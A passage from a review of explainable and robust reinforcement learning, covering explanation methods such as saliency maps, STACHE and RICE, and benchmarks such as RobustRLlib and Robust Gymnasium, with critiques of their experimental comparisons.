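Varied training protects a policy only against changes that somebody thought to include. An explanation of a finished policy might suggest a change they missed, by showing which cue the policy relies on. It might also show where the policy needs repair. Repair is attractive because retraining from scratch can be very expensive. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft at grandmaster level. AlphaStar took more than a month to train, and retraining an agent of that kind can cost millions of dollars.

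### What the methods return

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain and how they do it. A paper may explain a whole policy, one run of the agent or a single action. The survey separates post-hoc explanations from intrinsic ones, which come from a policy that people can read as it stands, such as a set of rules. Four post-hoc methods matter most for robustness:

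| Method | What it explains | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | One action | A heat map of the screen, showing where a change would most alter the network's output |
| Counterfactual state | One action | A similar state in which the policy acts differently |
| Important time steps | One run | The moments when the choice of action mattered most to the return |
| Distillation | The whole policy | A decision tree, program or set of rules that imitates the network |

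Some methods look inside the network instead. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use a model checker to find the states a policy can reach that are relevant to a safety requirement. They then look for neurons that tend to be active together in those states, to see which neurons and inputs have the most influence. This helps people interpret the policy but does not change it.

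### One decision, explained exactly

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, explain single actions in games whose state is a short list of variables. In the game Taxi, the variables are the taxi's column and row, the passenger's location and the destination. For a chosen state, STACHE returns two things:

- the **robustness region**, which is the connected set of similar states in which the policy takes the same action
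- the **minimal counterfactuals**, which are the closest states in which it takes a different one.

The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical variables, plus 1 for each category that differs. A taxi one column further right with a different destination is therefore at distance 2. The search spreads outwards from the chosen state:

1. Look up the policy's action in the chosen state.
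2. Look up its action in every state at distance 1 from that state.
3. If the action is the same, add the new state to the region and put its neighbours in the queue. If the action differs, record the state as a counterfactual and search no further from there.
4. Continue until the queue is empty. The recorded states closest to the chosen one are the minimal counterfactuals.

The search cannot miss the closest counterfactual, because every earlier state on a shortest path to it is closer and so has the original action. The search is exact and doesn't need the network's weights, but it has to query the policy once for every state it visits. For large regions, a shorter version stops once it has found all the closest counterfactuals.

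If the closest counterfactual is at distance 3, no change smaller than 3 can alter the action. A Lipschitz bound also certifies a radius within which the action cannot change, but that radius is only a lower bound. STACHE finds the exact radius but does not enlarge it.

Elashkin and Grumberg examined a DQN policy for Taxi at three stages of training. In one state, the taxi is at the passenger's location and should pick them up. The untrained policy drove into a wall, and its region contained 9 states. The half-trained and fully trained policies both picked the passenger up, with a region of 3 states that differed only in the destination, which doesn't matter for a pickup. Moving the taxi or the passenger made these policies drive instead. In another state, where the taxi has to drive to the passenger, the half-trained policy drove the wrong way, and its region contained only that state. The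 fully trained policy drove the right way, and its region contained 125 of the game's 500 states.

The size of the region does not show whether a decision is good. The region shrank from 9 states to 3 as the policy learned when to pick up passengers, and grew from 1 to 125 as it learned to drive. A policy that always drives north has a region of all 500 states because its action never changes, but it never delivers a passenger. In MiniGrid, a small grid world, the researchers call a PPO agent brittle where its region contains only 2 states. But an agent in a neighbouring cell or facing another way may be right to turn, so telling brittleness from precision requires knowing the best action in each neighbouring state.

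The counterfactuals are more useful for finding shortcuts because they identify the variable that changes the action, and a person can judge whether that variable should affect it. For example, if moving only the opponent's paddle changed a Pong policy's move, that would suggest the policy relies on the same shortcut that caused many Pong agents to fail.

STACHE also depends on people to choose meaningful variables, and its results are harder to interpret when the variables are raw pixels. It cannot detect a weakness to changed dynamics, because the region depends only on the policy and would be the same if the taxi's brakes failed.

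### Testing what saliency maps seem to show

Saliency maps are a common way to explain policies that act on pixels. A typical method blurs or covers one patch of the screen at a time and measures how much the network's output changes. People then look at the highlighted patches and infer what the policy is doing.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) checked how well such inferences are supported and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that the agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

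They then tested three claims of their own by changing the game state in a version of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. The agents were trained with A2C on Breakout and Amidar.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents have a reputation for aiming at gaps in the wall, because a ball that gets through can destroy many bricks from behind. The saliency map seemed to confirm this by highlighting such a gap, but the highlight did not follow the gap when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, even when they moved the ball and paddle too. When only the bricks moved, the highlight faded as they went left and grew stronger as they went right. If the agent had learned to recognise gaps, the highlight should have moved with the gap.

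In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, an enemy's saliency had no consistent relationship with its distance from the player over 1,000 frames, although people watching had the impression that nearby enemies were highlighted more strongly. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their saliency.

Tests partly supported the remaining claim, which was also about Amidar. The map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player, although a person would not need the score to choose a move. The researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died earlier, so it did depend on the score. One possible reason is that Amidar is deterministic, so an agent can use the score to track how far it has got along a memorised route.

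But the map did not show how the agent used the score. The highlight looked much the same under every change, while the loss of reward varied. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but do not explain behaviour without further tests. Here, the map drew attention to a real weakness, which the experiment confirmed. Korkmaz's images of the directions in which policies are sensitive would need similar experiments to establish what the policies use those pixels for.

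The study covers two games and one training algorithm. Its Breakout test measured whether the highlight moved, not where the agent sent the ball. The test therefore shows that the map was poor evidence for the claim about gaps, but the agent might still aim at them.

### Scores for faithfulness

Researchers also test automatically whether an explanation is faithful to the policy. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the usual test removes the inputs or time steps that the explanation marks as important and measures how far the agent's return falls. If disrupting the marked tenth of an episode lowers the return from 100 to 40, while disrupting a different tenth lowers it only to 85, the explanation has picked out moments that matter for the return.

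Atrey and colleagues point out that removing part of a game screen by blurring or covering it produces images the game never would, so the network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally plays.

Different faithfulness tests can also rank the same explanations differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces such disagreements, in machine learning generally, to differences in what each test compares, how it assesses each comparison and how it combines the results. Whether one method is judged more faithful than another therefore depends on the chosen test.

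Newer work also evaluates explanations written in ordinary language. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) introduces a benchmark for AI-written explanations of policies that play Crafter, a survival game, and its evaluation includes prompts for scoring how faithful an explanation is. Such scores are weaker evidence than testing an explanation by changing the game, because a judge can be persuaded by a plausible but false explanation.

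*xSRL* (2024) compares an explanation's estimates of risk and reward with the values the agent's policy produces. Among agents with an added safety mechanism, the most accurate risk estimates had a normalised error of 33.2%, and accuracy depended heavily on the mechanism. These explanations could therefore mislead someone who uses them to decide whether a repair has worked.

### Retraining from the moments that matter

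A program can use explanations to guide repair by retraining the agent from the states they mark as important. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) finds these states by training a second network, the mask, which decides at each step whether the agent follows its policy or acts at random. The mask learns to randomize as many actions as it can without lowering the agent's total reward, so the important steps are those where it keeps the policy's action.

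The same group's later method, RICE, trains the mask more simply. At each step the mask earns the agent's ordinary reward, plus a small bonus $\alpha$ if it makes the agent act at random:

$$R' = R + \alpha\, m, \qquad m = 1 \text{ if the action is random, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a car is on an empty, straight road, where one random steering movement doesn't lower its score. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the mask gains 0.01 by making the car steer at random. At a junction, a random movement might lower the score by 5 points, so the mask leaves the policy in control and the junction counts as important.

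RICE repairs the policy by continuing to train it with PPO. It starts some episodes from the most important state of an earlier run and the others from the normal starting point, and it adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar states to help the agent find better behaviour. StateMask's own repair method starts every episode from an important state and has no such reward.

The RICE experiments include a control that chooses the states at random and keeps everything else the same. The table shows final scores on four simulated robots and four applications. Higher scores are better.

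| Task | Before repair | More PPO | Important states only | RICE, random states | RICE, important states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
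| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Evading a malware detector | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

On the four robots, using random states gave 86% to 94% of the improvement from using important states, so most of the gain came from the extra training. The explanation mattered much more in the applications. In driving, important states raised the score by 6.7 points and random states by 1.4. In network defence, important states improved the policy, while random states made it worse.

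StateMask's repair method gives less support for using explanations to improve policies. It beat ordinary continued training on only three of the eight tasks, two of them by very small margins, and left the policy worse than before in network defence and driving. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the agent practises from too narrow a set of states. They didn't test a version that used random states, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the extra training.

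RICE needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. It also needs an original policy that already reaches most of the states a good policy would visit, since otherwise the mask has no useful states to mark. Some important states may not need more practice, because the policy already acts correctly there.

More importantly for robustness, these scores come from the environments the agents trained in. They show that an explanation can help raise nominal performance, but not whether the repaired policy performs better under a shift.

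There is also reason to doubt that this kind of repair would remove a shortcut. The mask marks moments when a random action would lower the return in training. An agent that runs to the end of every CoinRun level gets full reward there, so the mask might mark its jumps over monsters but would not reveal that the agent ignores the coin. Retraining from those jumps would make the agent better at reaching the end of the level, but its goal would still be wrong.

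### Explanations as instructions for new agents

An explanation can also help train other agents. *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022) describes an agent with a neural network and a small memory of states that the network was bad at evaluating. When the current state closely resembles a stored one, the agent relies mostly on the stored value. After training, the researchers run the agent once more. The explanation is a list of the stored states the agent relied on in that run, with the action it took and the estimated value for each.

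New agents received the list from the best agent and used the listed actions and values whenever they came near a listed state. On two grid worlds, the new agents solved the task in about 250 episodes, much sooner than agents without a list. Lists from half-trained agents also sped up early learning but usually led to worse final performance.

A control group received the same number of entries as the full explanation, but chosen at random from the states that the best agent had used from its memory. On the grid worlds, these agents learned only slightly more slowly than those with the full explanation, and still much faster than agents with no list. Most of the benefit there therefore came from receiving some of a successful agent's actions and values, not from how the entries were chosen. On a harder task, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, agents given the random selection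 did substantially worse, so the choice of entries mattered.

Extra training does not explain these gains, because the groups trained for the same number of episodes. But the best agent had already explored the task, and the list passed on what that agent had found. On the hill task, the best agent with an explanation did about as well as the best one without, so the explanation mainly made good results more common.

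Blakeman and Mareschal describe the resulting policies as more robust, meaning that average performance did not decline later in training. They did not change the environment. The list might even make adapting to such a change harder, because its entries stay fixed throughout training. If someone blocked the route it describes, the agent would keep trying the old actions near the listed states.

### Explanations for robust policies

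*RAISE* (2026) combines explanation with adversarial training. During training, an adversary interferes with the agent's actions, so that the robot executes

$$0.9\,a_{\text{policy}} + 0.1\,a_{\text{adversary}}.$$

If the policy's command is 1 and the adversary's is −1, the robot executes 0.8. The agent also learns a separate value for each part of the reward, such as moving forward, saving energy and staying upright. To explain why the agent chose one action over another, RAISE compares these values for the two actions under the same interference. The explanation is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the total loss. If the chosen action is 5 points better for staying upright, 2 worse for moving forward and 1 worse for saving energy, staying upright alone outweighs the loss of 3.

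In tests on three simulated robots under 121 combinations of mass and friction, the RAISE policies did better than policies trained without an adversary, but about the same as AR-DDPG, which trains against the same kind of adversary and gives no explanations. This agrees with the paper's proof that splitting the value into parts does not change the best policy. The robustness therefore came from the adversarial training, not the explanations.

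The scores are probably better than they would be in a true zero-shot test, because the researchers saved policies throughout training and, for each method, kept the one that did well in the most test conditions.

Explanations that account for the adversary are still useful, because RAISE's experiments show that ignoring the adversary can substantially change the explanation or make it wrong. If a robot slows down to guard against a push, an explanation that assumes no pushes might make its caution look like a mistake, and someone might then remove it.

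### Copying a policy into a readable form

Distillation is a borderline case, because it produces a new policy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, use a standard method to train a readable student, such as a decision tree, to imitate a neural network:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
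2. Train the tree to predict those actions.
3. Run the tree and record the states that it visits, with the action the network would have taken in each.
4. Add these examples to the data, train the tree again and repeat from step 3.

As in rapid motor adaptation, the third step covers states that the student reaches only through its own mistakes. A variant gives more weight to states where a bad action would greatly reduce the expected return. If the network's expected return is 10 and the worst action would reduce it to 2, the state gets a weight of 8, while a state where every action is equally good gets 0.

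Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 students in this way, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. The students almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, but they did worse on average on simulated robots and Atari games, although the Atari students received lists of objects instead of pixels. Trees tended to do best on Atari and small networks on the simple tasks, and no type of student offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

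These scores measure how well students perform in the original environment. The method doesn't correct the network's mistakes, because the student learns only from the network's answers. If the network follows the opponent's paddle in Pong, a student that copies it accurately will usually follow the paddle too.

A student can also differ from the network in ways that training does not reveal. When two cues almost always agree, both explain the network's actions equally well, so the tree might use the ball while the network uses the paddle. Such differences can matter a lot, as with the taxi networks of Gross and colleagues, which also learned by imitation and behaved identically until they were given more jobs.

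How much people can learn from reading the tree therefore depends on whether the tree or the network runs afterwards. If the tree replaces the network, people can read the rules that will choose the actions and correct bad rules. If the network keeps running, the tree only approximates it and may mislead people about what the network will do after a shift.

Some methods train the network to be easier to approximate. *ATA* (2025) groups similar states during training and ensures that all states in a group lead to the same action. It reports up to 26.63% higher fidelity than earlier methods with competitive rewards, and people became better at predicting what the agent would do. Because the grouping happens during training, this approach is closer to built-in readability than to post-hoc explanation.

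### How to compare repair with built-in robustness

None of these studies compares explanation-guided repair with a built-in method under the same shifts, and there may be no such study yet. RICE compares ways of retraining but does not test them under a shift in its main experiments. RAISE tests its policies under shifts but does not use its explanations to change the policies. Repairing the Pong agents recovered performance under a shift, but the study did not compare the repair with a built-in method or with people trying to find the fault without an explanation.

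A suitable experiment could start with ten trained policies for each of several tasks, such as Pong, CoinRun and a walking robot. Each policy would then go through every one of the following treatments:

| Treatment | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Continue ordinary training | The effect of extra training alone |
| Retrain from randomly chosen states | The effect of varied starting points |
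| Retrain from states that an explanation marks | The added value of an automatic explanation |
| A person studies recordings of the agent and chooses a repair | What people can find without an explanation |
| A person studies the recordings and an explanation, then chooses a repair | What the explanation adds to a person's judgement |

Another group of policies would train from scratch with a built-in method suited to the task, such as object-based input for Pong, regret-based training for CoinRun and adversarial training for the robot.

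Every treatment would need the same amount of simulated experience, including the steps used to train a mask. Neither the people choosing repairs nor the designers of the built-in methods should know the test shifts, or they could prepare for them. The tests would change one thing at a time, such as the opponent's behaviour, the coin's position or the friction of the floor, and record the return before and after each change.

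How much an explanation helps robustness probably depends on the type of shift. People can recognise a suspicious cue in an explanation, such as the displayed score in Amidar, and remove it or vary it in training. Explanations help less with changed dynamics, such as a slippery floor, because the policy may fail there without relying on any suspicious cue.

The amount of training each method needs also matters. If adversarial training from scratch needs 100 million steps and a repair needs 10 million, the repair could be the better choice even if it recovered somewhat less of the lost return. But if the policy needed several rounds of explanation and repair, each for a different shortcut, the saving in steps would shrink, and people's time would have to be counted as well.

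## Tests that compare many methods under the same changes

Most of the experiments so far were run by the researchers who designed the method being tested. Each team chose its own tasks, disturbances and baselines, so the results are hard to compare. Shared benchmarks test many policies under the same changes, which shows how large the average gains are and whether a method that handles one kind of shift also handles others.

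### Seventeen robust methods and 273 settings

*RobustRLlib* covers 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones. The six earlier libraries and benchmarks it lists each evaluated at most four robust algorithms. Some of its algorithms learn online, by practising in the environment. These include RARL, domain randomisation, ATLA, and ATLA-SA, which adds memory and the penalty on sharp reactions. Others learn offline, from a fixed set of about a million recorded steps.

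The main test compared 14 robust algorithms with the six standard ones under 220 settings, half for online and half for offline learners. Each setting changed one thing, such as gravity, friction or motor strength, at one of four severity levels. For the simulated robot Hopper, gravity was 0.9 or 1.1 times normal at the mildest level and 0.6 or 1.4 times at the strongest. Another 44 settings varied the kind of disturbance, and nine more included combined shifts.

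The researchers trained each algorithm with five random seeds, froze the resulting policies and ran each one for 20 episodes per setting. To compare tasks with different rewards, they converted the average return $\bar R$ into a score:

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

On Hopper, $R_{\min}$ is a random policy's return (about −20) and $R_{\max}$ is an expert's (about 3,234), so a return of 1,607 scores 50.

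Robust algorithms as a group scored higher at every level of severity, by 10.3 points at the mildest and 5.1 at the strongest. The scores of both groups fell as the shifts grew.

That lead overstates what the robust methods add, because it compares groups with different members. Six of the 14 robust algorithms learn online, but only two of the six standard ones do, and the two kinds of learner faced partly different tasks. The benchmark also compares robust algorithms with the standard algorithm each one builds on:

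| Type of robust method | Lead over the average of all six standard algorithms | Lead over its own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes how the policy learns (such as ATLA) | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Online, changes the training environment (such as RARL) | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, changes how the policy learns | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, changes or adds data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, learns from generated futures | 9.8 | 2.5 |

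The last column includes only methods whose base algorithm is among the six, which leaves one method in each of the third and fourth rows. The three methods in the bottom row build on IQL, a standard offline algorithm that already scored about 7 points above the standard average. Their remaining gain of 2.5 points has a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9, so it may be zero. The online gains are clearer, with intervals starting at about 3 points.

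### Where each method led

The 44 settings that varied the kind of disturbance all used Hopper. The disturbances affected its observations, motor commands, dynamics or timing, or the reward signal during training. Among the online methods, SAC with domain randomisation (DR-SAC) did best under changed dynamics and delays, and ATLA-SA did best under disturbed observations and motor commands.

Each therefore led on the shift it targets and on one it doesn't. RARL also targets dynamics but did not lead there. ATLA-SA's memory may explain its lead on motor commands, because one of the tests used a constant motor error, which a policy can detect if it remembers recent steps. Its lead on observations is less certain than it looks, because two of the five observation tests use an attack that works only on networks without memory. That lead may rest mainly on the other three tests, which use random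 noise.

The researchers then tested the strongest online algorithm, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline algorithm, RORL, on several shifts at once. On Hopper, they changed friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the robot's torso, added noise to its motors and delayed its commands. On Pusher, in which a simulated arm pushes an object to a target, they changed the arm's physics, sensors and timing, and moved the target. Both algorithms fell below half of their nominal scores, and the combined shifts lowered scores more than any single shift did.

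Changed dynamics lowered scores the most on both tasks. On Hopper, delay came second, lowering the score by about two thirds even though it was only one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds). On Pusher, moving the target came second and lowered the score by about a quarter.

Which shift looks most harmful depends on how large the researchers make each one. In Pusher, the arm's link masses ranged from 0.03 to 32 times normal, and its joint damping reached 1,800 times normal. Moving the target 25 centimetres is mild by comparison.

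### Doing the task and staying within limits

Another test, on two simulated robots, scored performance and safety separately. One robot arm had to pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimetres under 14 conditions outside the range randomised in training, such as unusually slippery handles or longer delays. The test also recorded how often the arm stayed within a budget for how much it could strain its joints against their limits.

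PPO with domain randomisation and SPiDR-PPO, a method designed for safety, both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. But SPiDR-PPO stayed within the joint budget in 84% of episodes, and PPO with domain randomisation in 0%. A benchmark that measured only whether the drawer opened would have given the two policies the same score.

SPiDR-PPO trains under randomised dynamics with a limit on the safety cost. It also predicts the next state under several versions of the dynamics and adds 0.075 times the variance of the predictions to the cost, so the policy learns to avoid actions whose results depend heavily on the exact physics.

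The randomised policy had no such budget in its objective. Nothing in training discouraged it from straining its joints, so it probably did so even without a shift. The result therefore shows that randomising the physics protects only what the objective rewards, and is not evidence that a policy's priorities change under a shift. SPiDR-PPO uses a budget rather than an ordered list of goals, so how a lexicographic policy would do on the drawer is still unknown.

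The other robot was a walking humanoid. The two highest-scoring policies stayed upright for a full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

Another test used $\pi_{0.5}$, the vision-language-action model that Shi and colleagues also adapted. The researchers trained it on demonstrations of two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then changed eight aspects of the simulation. At the strongest levels tested, the policy kept 95% of its nominal performance under changed gravity but only 33% when the camera images were blurred. The blur changed the images by 13%, while a brightness change altered them about seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

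A limit on how strongly a policy reacts per unit of input change would therefore have been a poor guide to which image change was dangerous. The model learned by imitation, and the researchers scored how closely the arms followed the recorded movements, not whether the battery went in. A small deviation could still make the task fail, so 0.95 does not mean the model succeeded 95% as often.

### An earlier benchmark with noise in different places

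*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 60 tasks in which a program can disturb observations, rewards, motor commands or the environment. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can occur during both training and testing or only during testing.

In one experiment, PPO trained without noise on the simulated HalfCheetah earned a return of 5,751. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 after training reduced the return to 901 when the noise affected observations and to 3,790 when it affected motor commands. The same amount of noise is not equally severe in both places, so these figures don't show that PPO is inherently weaker at handling poor sensors. Policies trained with the same amount of noise in their rewards earned 6,812 in undisturbed tests, but part of that gain may be chance because the policies being compared were trained separately.

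The tests of robust algorithms disturbed training as well as testing, so they measured how well an algorithm learns in a disturbed environment, not how a finished policy handles a new one. Gu and colleagues also gave different algorithms different tasks. In two robot-arm tasks, RSC was steadier than ATLA. RSC rewrites stored experience to break misleading correlations, and these tasks contained such correlations, for example between a door's distance and the height of its handle. ATLA prepares for false observations instead, which put it at a disadvantage. Two of the benchmark's creators had also helped design RSC, so a test by another group would be more persuasive.

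Another test used a language model as an adversary. The model received a description of the task and the robot's current state and reward, then replaced the state with a false one. This reduced PPO's performance more than random noise over the same range did.

### Rankings that depend on what changed

Even when every method faces the same task, the best one can depend on which part of the task changes. Wibowo and colleagues tested this with DQN, A2C and PPO on a 30 by 30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal. The agent saw only the area around it. After 250 episodes, the researchers changed one part of the task and let the agents continue learning for another 150. The table gives the average success rate over five runs:

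| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Observations: the agent's view shifted by one cell along both axes | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Dynamics: the obstacles started to move | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Initial state: the agent started on the right, not at the bottom | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Policy implementation: rounded network outputs | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
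| Reward: moving cost more, and hitting an obstacle or reaching the goal counted for less | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

DQN was the best of the three when the obstacles moved and the worst when the view shifted, while PPO did the reverse. Wibowo and colleagues combine final performance, average performance and speed of recovery into one score. The leader stays the same under this score for four of the five changes, but PPO comes first for rounded outputs.

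Results varied widely between runs, and several differences were small compared with this variation. PPO had learned the least before the change and so had the most room to improve, which means some of its apparent resilience to the shifted view may be ordinary learning.

The experiment provides little evidence about zero-shot robustness. Each success rate averages the last 50 episodes, so the first episode after a change can move it by at most 0.02. The paper's measure of immediate impact is the difference between the averages just before and just after that episode, so it looks tiny even when a policy fails at once.

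Their reanalysis of a benchmark for control from images gives evidence of a similar reversal in zero-shot tests. On the robot-hand tasks, PIE-G beat another method, SGQN, after severe colour changes (60% against 32%) but lost to it after severe camera changes (16% against 51%).

### What the comparisons cannot separate

These benchmarks test each robustness technique together with its base algorithm. When DR-SAC beats RARL on Hopper, the difference could come from randomisation or from SAC, since RARL builds on PPO or TRPO. *RobustRLlib* found that methods like SAC, which reuse old experience, generally scored higher on walking robots, while methods like PPO did better in a maze and a car-racing game. A robust method can therefore look good on a task because its base algorithm suits that task.

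ATLA and ATLA-SA also trained for longer than PPO, about 5 million steps compared with 2 million. The researchers kept ATLA's original settings, so the same imbalance exists in the experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, where ATLA improved greatly on PPO and SA-PPO under attack. PPO was still improving between 1 and 2 million steps in the newer benchmark, so some of ATLA's advantage may come from longer training. Training PPO for 5 million steps would test this.

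Some methods also received more tuning. PPO used the same settings on all three walking robots, while ATLA-SA used different learning rates and disturbance sizes for each. Training conditions can also overlap with test conditions. DR-SAC was trained on those robots with gravity, body size and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, and the mildest tests used 0.9 and 1.1.

Differences in resource use can also confound these comparisons. In the cloud-computing study by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, SAC missed its service targets less often than PPO, but it ran 3.19 to 3.78 copies of the service on average, compared with PPO's 2.68 to 3.18. Zhang, Sun and colleagues call this extra cost a "transfer tax". Spare capacity would make almost any controller look more robust to bursts of traffic, so a fair comparison would give each method the same budget. Aiming for processors that are 50% busy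 instead of 70% could also have made the fixed rule safer.

Methods with different objectives often use different networks too. In *RobustRLlib*, the policy network for Hopper had two layers of 64 units under PPO (about 5,000 weights) and two layers of 256 under SAC (about 70,000). ATLA-SA has memory, which standard PPO lacks, so its gain could come from the memory, the adversary, the penalty, the extra training or some combination.

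To separate the network from the objective, researchers would have to train every combination of the two. Suppose the scores under a shift were:

| | Standard objective | Robust objective |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 30 | 50 |
| Network with memory | 45 | 55 |

Someone who compared only the first and last combinations would credit the robust method with 25 points. In the full table, memory adds 15 points under the standard objective but only 5 under the robust one, so memory and the robust objective partly substitute for each other. Comparing the two objectives on the standard network alone would credit the robust objective with 20 points, but it adds only 10 to a network that already has memory.

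### Looking for a fair test of architecture

A fair test would change only the network. Every version would receive the same information and train with the same reward, algorithm and number of steps. Different networks often need different learning rates, so each should get the same number of tuning attempts rather than identical settings. The researchers would have to finish tuning before they saw the test shifts, and report scores both with and without the shifts.

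Barbara and colleagues' comparison of Lipschitz-bounded layers meets most of these conditions, since their Pong policies differed mainly in layer type and the limit on sensitivity. But they tested only small disturbances of the image, not changes to the gameplay.

The closest test of larger shifts concerns programmatic policies, which are short, readable programs used instead of neural networks. Several studies had concluded that these programs cope better with unfamiliar conditions than neural networks do. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and Zilles (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined the experiments of four papers and found that neural networks could do as well as the programs after simple changes to their training. One change was to use a simpler network with the same kind of short input the programs received. Another was to use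 a reward that allowed safer behaviour, because a car that learns to drive slowly generalises better than one that learns to drive as fast as possible.

In those experiments, much of the advantage credited to programs probably came from their input and reward. The re-examination does not isolate the effect of the network, because the changes included simpler inputs and different rewards, and it does not show that programs never help. Rajabpour and colleagues propose new tests that require, for example, a stack, which is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. A robot exploring a branching tunnel can store each turn on a stack and retrace its route by undoing the last turn first. A program that does this works as well for 50 turns as for five, but a network trained on short tunnels may do worse on long ones.

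No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested every combination of several networks and several objectives under the same shifts. The drawer experiment could be extended to do this by repeating its five methods with a second network, since all five used PPO and the same amount of primary training experience, about 157 million steps.
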